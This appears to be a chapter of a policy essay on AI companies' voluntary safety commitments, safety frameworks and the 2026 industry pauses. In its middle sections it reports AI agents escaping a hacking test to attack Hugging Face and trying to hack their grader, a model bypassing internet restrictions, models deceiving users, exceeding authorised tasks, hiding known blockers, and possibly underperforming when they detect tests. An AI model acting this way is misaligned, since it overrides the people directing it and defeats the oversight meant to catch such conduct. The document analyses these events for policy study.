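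One principle was that teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another called for "strict safety and control measures" on AI that could improve itself. But the participants didn't specify the measures, or what should happen to a team that cut corners. The biologists of 1975 had specified equipment for each level of risk, so a visitor could tell whether a laboratory was complying. Nobody could have checked an AI company this way in 2017. The 90% rule probably made the principles less specific, because people can agree on aims while disagreeing about measures.

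### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The most relevant promise was "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means having people attack a model, or coax it into dangerous behaviour, to find its weaknesses. The companies did not promise to withhold a model that did badly in these tests. Outside testers might see the results, but each company chose its own testers. The White House had no inspectors or penalties. The companies intended to keep the promises until laws covering the same issues took effect.

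Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was the first major *safety framework*, a written policy in which a company names dangerous capability levels and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did. Anthropic would then need stronger protections against theft and misuse. If it became able to train bigger models than it could protect, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

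Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company, and Anthropic promised to publish any changes. An employee might notice a breach, but outsiders depended on what the company told them. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

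Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made a similar promise to the British and South Korean governments. Each would decide which risks were intolerable and set thresholds for them. Each committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

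The Seoul promise covered development as well as release, so in principle it was very strict. But companies could make their own thresholds hard to cross by setting them high or never defining them clearly. The companies promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but they could withhold sensitive commercial information, and governments gained no right to inspect anything.

### How researchers scored the promises

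In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on that promise, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

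The study measured how much an outsider could verify, so a company that scored zero for security may still have had good defences for its weights and kept quiet about them, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. Colleagues, customers and journalists need information they can verify before they can disapprove of a company. The study is weaker evidence of whether companies would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice, because most of the White House promises required fairly small ones.

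The Seoul promise to publish a framework was easy to check. METR, a research group that tests AI models and had helped develop the idea of these policies, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. By then the number of signatories had grown to 20. Elon Musk's company xAI released only a draft in time for the Paris summit. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed when xAI missed its own deadline for a final version. xAI published that version in August.

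*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were demanding, so a low score doesn't mean that a company had done nothing. But hardly any company had specified a level of capability at which it would pause development, although in Seoul they had promised not to develop models whose risks they couldn't contain. The missing thresholds matter more than the low scores, because without them outsiders can't tell when a company has broken that promise.

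Some promises failed in ways that outsiders could see. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, and published safety information about it only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and it suffered no obvious loss. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Unnamed sources told *Fortune* that the team never received it. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. The promise was hard to keep because researchers who wanted to build products needed the same computers.

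### Voluntary promises compared with other arrangements

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares the companies' promises with five other arrangements. Rost asked the same six questions about each and chose one of four ratings, from strong to failing. The table uses simpler names for some of his categories.

| Arrangement | Public justification | Accountability | Outside power to correct | Protection from arbitrary power | Authority at the right level | Resilience |
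|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| US regulation of medical AI | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
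| UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary promises | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

The promises did worst, with four failing grades out of six. For accountability, Rost asked whether outsiders could see what a company did, make it explain itself and impose consequences. His examples include the end of OpenAI's team, which led to no outside review, and Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its policy. Some observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, but no outside body could object to it. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to receive its level 3 protections, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders those protections had to stop from stealing the model.

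This episode also counts partly in Anthropic's favour. The company could not rule out that Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it added the stronger safeguards before release, as its policy required. The promise changed the product, although the company had softened one of the requirements just beforehand and could keep the promise without giving up the model.

Rost's ratings warrant some caution. He designed the framework, applied it alone and offers the results as hypotheses for other raters to test. Several of his questions are about outside powers, which a voluntary promise lacks by definition, so its poor marks were predictable. He was also inconsistent in places. He rated the outside power to correct companies as "strained" because companies can correct themselves, although his question was about outside mechanisms. He acknowledges that another rater might have chosen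 "failing". He also describes self-reporting as the only check on the companies, but mentions in his account of the British institute that some of them let it test models before release.

The British institute employs experts and publishes its findings, which earned it an adequate rating for accountability. But a company can refuse it access, and the institute can't stop a release, whereas American medical regulators can recall a device. Better information alone can't stop a company that is willing to accept criticism.

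### The escape clauses

Anthropic's first policy already had an exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if, for example, a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in the policy's October 2024 version made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because its own model would then add little to the risk. It would also tell the public the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate.

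OpenAI adopted a similar provision in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

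OpenAI's reason has some merit, because keeping a model off the market does little good if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable and whether its own change was harmless. The reasoning also works badly when several companies use it. Suppose each of five companies would add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster by loosening its safeguards. After the first does so, each of the other four can call its own contribution small, yet together they raise the added risk from one point to five. If each company only has to be a little safer than its most careless rival, every company's standard depends on how careless that rival is.

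Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that in the same revision the company had also stopped requiring tests of model versions trained further for a particular purpose, unless it planned to release the weights. He said he was fine with OpenAI changing its commitments but wanted it to be open about doing so.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over military uses. The revision dropped a separate promise, that Anthropic would pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also separated the safeguards it would adopt alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and promised to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

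Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic feared that if careful developers paused, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. It also argued that its tests often gave ambiguous results, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve the strongest security on its own.

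Chris Painter of METR saw the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI. He welcomed the plan to publish more but worried that without a fixed point at which the company had to stop, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Anthropic's critics can add that competitors were already racing in 2023, when the company made the pledge. That year an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, defended such policies in an essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*. The pledge was supposed to give people a reason to trust the company under pressure, and some recruits may have joined because of it. Anthropic withdrew the pledge without ever announcing a pause under it, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept its promise.

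If disapproval of the change hurt Anthropic at all, it didn't stop the company's record share sale nine months later. The sale doesn't prove that investors were indifferent to the pledge, because by then they had many other reasons to buy.

### The payoff of stopping alone

In both versions of the earlier payoff table, a company does worst when it restrains itself while its rival races. A company that promises to stop whatever its rivals do commits itself to that outcome if any of them refuses to stop. Drawing on older work on social dilemmas, Dasdan points out that this can happen even when every actor understands the shared danger. He adds that with more actors, each one's restraint achieves less, but the temptation to abandon it stays the same.

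This makes Anthropic's change understandable, and a conditional promise isn't necessarily weak. The most successful teams in the pledge model described earlier often made their restraint conditional too, but they could punish a partner that broke its pledge. Anthropic's rivals had not made a matching promise to pause, and Anthropic had no way to punish a rival that broke such a promise.

The condition in version 3.0 is also hard to meet. A company six months ahead of its rivals can pause for three months and still be ahead, but a company level with them falls behind as soon as it pauses. In November 2026 the research group Epoch found the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI "neck and neck" on its index of AI capabilities, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When the leaders are that close, neither has much of a lead, and a pause would soon put it behind.

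The payoffs in the table also cover only the companies. If a disaster would hurt millions of people who own no shares in either company, the public may want a company to stop even when stopping leaves the company with nothing. The public can't get that from a promise that lapses when a competitor races.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI dropped a planned release in September 2026 without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. It had planned to launch its model GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled the launch and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

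Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks that people had authorised without checking with them first. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than an earlier model at staying within its authorised scope, so the new version was worse at something the company had advertised.

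Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", or avoiding work, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But she said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

OpenAI had several possible motives besides caution. During a test that summer, a large group of its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI and was asking a court to stop it from launching new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Another incident could have hurt the company in court and in Congress. The defects also made the product worse, because a business that gives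 an agent access to its files needs to know what the agent has done.

Jain's explanation may still be true, since a company can hold back a model both because it is unsafe and because selling it would be bad for business. But mixed motives make it hard to credit the decision to a norm. OpenAI would have had some reason to fix an agent that misled its customers even if nobody in the field had expected restraint.

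It is also unclear whether OpenAI was keeping a specific promise. The Seoul commitments and the company's own framework rely on thresholds for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, whereas Jain described a release standard covering honesty and obedience to limits. OpenAI applied its framework more directly earlier that month in its plans for GPT-6 Astra, limiting access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is better evidence that people responsible for safety could stop a launch than that the company felt bound by a written pledge.

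By making this decision, OpenAI lost the chance to sell an improved model in October. Anthropic launched a rival model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day as the decision, and OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. But the loss was limited. OpenAI still had a strong product in GPT-6 Astra, which it had started selling only a few weeks earlier, and it kept the research that went into the abandoned version. Around the same time, it had also paused training of its most capable models, a separate decision that it later reversed.

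OpenAI gave up several weeks of sales when it cancelled GPT-6.1, but it kept competing. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "a new standard for professional work". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the company's claim that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of complex office tasks at a fraction of the cost. The launch came days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

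GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released after the delay, still had at least one problem of the kind that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". In passages that thezvi quotes, the report says the new model did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than the version OpenAI shelved.

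A promise to stop at a dangerous capability depends on tests that reveal the capability, and tests of GPT-6.2 Astra disagreed. OpenAI's biological tests found little progress since GPT-6, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. The model also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it, and thezvi suspects that it noticed some of the tests and did worse on them than it could have. But the tests may simply have measured different skills.

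Rost contrasts AI testing with nuclear inspection. An inspector can count centrifuges and measure uranium, but a test of an AI model can show only that an ability is present, not that it is absent. OpenAI has started to prepare for a model that crosses its "Critical" threshold in biology. Its framework requires safeguards at that level while a model is still in development, so the company would have to detect the danger before the model was finished.

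## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI

In the second half of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI began to argue for what they called *pacing*, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. This is looser than a promise to stop when a model reaches a dangerous capability. A company can pace its work without first proving that a particular model is dangerous, but outsiders have no fixed point at which they can say the company has broken its word.

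Companies had talked about slowing down before. According to The Next Web, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in the first half of 2026 and then released a powerful model it had been holding back. In February, it had dropped its pledge to pause even if other companies did not. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Jared Kaplan argued that a company that stopped training while others went ahead would lose the credibility to talk about risks.

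### An intrusion and a letter from employees

In mid-July, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Amodei writes that they also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The economic damage was minimal.

OpenAI's rivals soon disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic said on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations during tests. Meta reported an intrusion by its Muse model on 5 August. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google admitted that Gemini had got into three companies the previous May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. The disclosures left AI companies in somewhat the same position as nuclear operators after Three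 Mile Island, because none could easily dismiss the problem as a competitor's carelessness.

That July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their main request, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, was for the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked for the means to slow down and left open when anyone should use them, though news agencies described this as a call for a coordinated slowdown.

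Unlike the Google staff who protested against Project Maven, the signatories addressed a government. The letter therefore posed little threat to their employers, and some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed it too. But it showed people at each company that many of their counterparts elsewhere had the same worry, which is valuable knowledge in an assurance game.

### OpenAI's pause in August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework.

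OpenAI's main measure was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for succeeding. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, restarting it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped running its best models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let such work resume case by case. It also expanded automated monitoring, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

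OpenAI's written internal rules gave it a reason to do some of this, because they required stronger safeguards before work could continue on a model with critical hacking abilities (ARY News, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, 2026). The August pause is therefore somewhat better evidence that a company's own promises can constrain it than the later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is.

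The pause was much less useful as a signal to rivals, because a competitor that wanted to match it could not have known its details. The two weeks were already over when OpenAI announced them. The company would not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal speed, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which cites the Guardian.

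On 31 August, Anthropic similarly announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external tests of hacking ability. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought the companies had not yet used the time for serious preventive controls.

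### Amodei's essay and the people who endorsed it

Pressure from inside the companies grew in early September. On the 9th Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post reproduced in am730's *OpenAI據報擬放慢研發AI 阿特曼冀業界跟隨* (2026), he wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Two days later Bloomberg reported that Altman had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with other companies. Bloomberg also warned that rivals might be hard to persuade, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

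Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers would have learned little from them. Current models can do both, and he argued that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over computers across the internet.

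His plan had three steps. Companies would let in embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic committed to just the first step, the only one it could take alone.

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to an AI company as an employee. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. They could also independently check a company's claim that it had stopped a training run, which OpenAI's August pause had lacked.

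Amodei's competitors quickly supported the essay. Altman agreed and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also welcomed a more deliberate pace. Altman said on 14 September that progress should be slower than it could be but should not stop. He thought companies should first do what they could themselves, and wanted governments to help mainly with international coordination.

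Most of this support required no sacrifice. Musk's three words did not commit xAI to any action. The pledge on evaluators was more substantial, though thezvi thinks it has not been fully kept. According to him, both companies have let evaluators in but have shown them less than an employee would see, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets.

Even partial access gave outside researchers useful information that they could not have worked out from Anthropic's product launches. In the autumn, the company invited researchers from METR to review internal data and interview staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the increase came from AI's own help, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The finding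 was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was asking everybody to slow down.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI paused again later in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, says the cause was an internal model that got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This pause was broader than the one in August. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause covered all other training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools.

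OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards. By 17 November it had finished and released GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pause did not keep it out of the market for long. The company later said stopping had come at a "real competitive cost". Its president, Greg Brockman, gave one indication of this in an interview, where he said OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security drive after the Hugging Face incident, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

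Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an embarrassing failure. Companies in many industries halt work after an accident, because carrying on could lead to another one and to lawsuits. A norm of pacing would also have to lead companies to slow down when nothing had recently gone wrong.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic came closer to that on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model that month and would now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. Amodei said no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the decision. He also said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

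The company used the six-week wait to move staff and strengthen its defences, which makes the wait harder to dismiss. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal.

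Anthropic announced two other restraints. It paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is a first attempt to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. It gives people time to notice problems with a model before it helps design the next one.

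Anthropic continued to sell its existing models and had updated its top Mythos and Fable lines in recent months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects also continued, and Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that they would make up for some of the lost time. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

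The delay seems to have gone further than Anthropic's written policy required. Since February, the policy had been that the company would not pause on its own without a significant lead. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So Anthropic either considered a few months a significant lead or decided that six weeks was too short to endanger its position. The second explanation fits Kaplan's argument better, because a company that delays one training run from November to January stays at the frontier and keeps its credibility.

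### OpenAI's reply

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published their own essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed two principles for the whole industry but did not announce another pause. The first principle would limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, and the limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The second would require a company to show it had adequate safeguards before it passed each of a series of capability thresholds. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to say the same.

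They suggested basing the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and better models have lower perplexity. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promised to publish its own progress, even though competitors could learn from the figures.

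A shared measure would be an advance, because companies can't agree to stay below a level that each measures differently. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* lists serious problems with using perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. OpenAI also calculates its figures from internal code that outsiders can't check.

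Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. But they described the underlying difficulty well, writing that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals kept to comparable standards. In the assurance game described earlier, such doubt can be enough to make a company race. The two essays of 30 November probably raised each company's confidence in the other a little. Amodei also praised OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he wanted the law to set the limits because he doubted that companies would police themselves.

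### Google, Meta, Nvidia and the White House

A norm that only two companies hold is fragile, and the other large American developers were less committed. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body in July to test frontier models across the industry, and that other AI leaders endorsed the idea. Google meanwhile kept launching models. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, eighteen days after Amodei's first essay, though it restricted access at first (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Google's public support was mainly for testing models before release, rather than for slowing their development.

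Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position is coherent, since a company can delay a faulty product without agreeing to a shared pace of development. It also leaves Meta free to accelerate whenever it judges its own work safe.

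A slowdown would be against Nvidia's interests, because it sells the chips that companies use for training. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, does not seem to have answered Amodei directly, but in the same week Huang told Congress in a written statement that "America must win the global AI competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026).

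The White House took a similar position. Trump had vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, and Clayton, who heads his Super Intelligence Force, also rejected a pause. The administration did get the main companies to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Unlike the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, it did not punish any company for slowing down. But it did not help companies slow down together, and Amodei's second step would need that help.

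### Did anyone take advantage?

Arguments against acting alone rest on the fear that rivals will use the time to get ahead. The events of autumn 2026 don't yet show whether this will happen. Google launched Gemini 4 and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 before Anthropic announced its delay, and both companies must have begun work on those models much earlier, so neither launch can have been a response to the delay.

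By early December, no reliable evidence had emerged that customers were leaving Anthropic because of the delay, and there was little reason to expect any so soon. Customers were still using models that Anthropic had already trained. They would notice the late start to pretraining only when the next model arrived late, probably well into 2027.

Anthropic's share price is a poor substitute for customer data. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's announcement, but they had been trading for less than two weeks, and the company's value had already fallen from about $2 trillion on its first day of trading to roughly $1.3 trillion. With swings that large, nobody can separate investors' opinion of one essay from everything else that moved the price.

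If a rival has a clear chance to pull ahead while Anthropic waits, its response will be the better test. Speeding up would show that it saw Amodei's restraint as an opportunity, while slowing down too, without a recent accident of its own, would be the first good evidence of a norm.

### How much six weeks is worth

By Amodei's figures, the delay is a sizeable part of Anthropic's advantage. If an American company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay gives up about half of that lead. The delay is therefore a bigger sacrifice than it might look from outside the industry.

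The pause does much less to slow AI as a whole. Suppose METR's estimate is right and Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as last year. In a full year, it would make 104 weeks' worth of progress at last year's pace. If it stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make 92, compared with 52 the year before. This calculation overstates the pause's effect, because Anthropic stopped only one stage of its work, and a company can prepare data and plan experiments during a pause and then go faster afterwards.

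The 14-day wait is similarly modest. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. If a company produced a better model every four months, that rule would keep its researchers two or three models behind the latest one, whereas Anthropic's would keep them one model behind for two weeks. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, so he evidently considers two weeks too short for the danger. The difference probably reflects how far he thinks a company can go alone.

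Anthropic could probably go somewhat further. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company that isn't in front can still use his method to pull rivals towards good practices to some extent, and thezvi takes this as a reason not to race for first place. The concession weakens the case for protecting every week of the lead but doesn't remove it, because a company far behind the frontier would also lose revenue, recruits and access to the newest models for study.

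### The Chinese companies

Amodei's second step covers only companies in democratic countries. He estimates that American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and wants to keep them ahead with export controls on advanced chips while governments explore an agreement. By that estimate, the United States could slow down for a few months, but not a few years, and still lead.

The size of the lead is uncertain, and the Stanford survey mentioned earlier found only a small gap in test scores. That gap can't be converted directly into months, and a model can score almost as well as another while being much less useful. But anyone who thinks the true lead is a few weeks will consider even Anthropic's delay reckless.

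The AI Futures Project replies that slowing down in America would also slow China. Chinese companies can train their models on the outputs of better American ones, a method called distillation, and they can steal weights and algorithms. When American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. Anthropic spent part of its delay making theft harder, which strengthens this reply.

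The argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which outsiders can only guess. To the extent that Chinese researchers make their own discoveries, an American slowdown lets them catch up. The argument could also make Chinese companies less willing to join. If they expect the Americans to use the time to protect their lead, they have more reason to see pacing as a tactic rather than a shared norm. thezvi complains that Amodei has never said plainly whether he would support a pause that everybody joined, including China. A clear answer would help other countries judge whether he objects to stopping alone or to stopping at all.

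### Why companies can't simply agree

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google met in private and agreed not to train a better model before the summer, the agreement could closely resemble a cartel holding back a product. Amodei alludes to this when he writes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

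A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that a profession can't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI company that defended a joint slowdown by saying that the race was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

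The law gives companies more room to agree on safety tests, since common standards can improve products and still let customers choose between them. A company can also slow down by itself and say so publicly. But the law makes it risky for rivals to exchange the firm promises that would help most in an assurance game, so each has to move first and hope that the others follow. This helps explain why the 2026 attempt to slow frontier AI took the form of essays and separate decisions.

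Antitrust law is a real obstacle, but companies can also use it as an excuse. It doesn't stop a company from extending its own pause or giving embedded evaluators fuller access. OpenAI could have announced its August pause when it began rather than when it ended.

### Who gains from going slower

Critics suspect that pacing serves the business interests of the companies that call for it. Siegler lists three cynical explanations: the leaders want to keep rivals from catching up, they needed to cut wild spending before going public, or they had run out of computing power. He also takes seriously the possibility that they were frightened by what they saw.

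The charge that a slowdown protects the leading company applies better to an agreement than to a delay by one company. Live in the Future, a blog hostile to Anthropic's plans, argues that a coordinated pause would freeze the industry while Anthropic leads it. That would be true if every company stopped on the same day, but when Anthropic waits alone, its competitors can close the gap. A capability threshold like the one Altman and Brockman propose would also favour the followers, who could keep advancing until they reached it while the leaders waited for better safeguards. Critics are therefore right to be most suspicious of a rule that slows every company by the same amount.

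There is better evidence for the charge about money. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% of it went on serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Much of the rest paid for training and research, so investors may welcome a slower pace because it could improve profits. Computers that aren't training a new model can also serve customers, and OpenAI was short of computers in September, when heavy use of Astra led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

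The restraint is still useful despite these motives, because a saving on computing reduces *G*, the gain from defection, and so makes the norm easier to keep. But the saving also makes the delays of 2026 weaker evidence that disapproval, or a sense of duty, can hold back a company. Anthropic's shareholders have so far accepted a delay that may save them money, and they have not yet had to wait while a rival sold a much better model.

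## From company practice to law

Anthropic can end its delay at any time, and its rivals never had to join it. A law could bind all of them. So far, lawmakers have been most willing to require what careful companies were already doing, and the clearest example is the safety framework.

### How the safety framework became law

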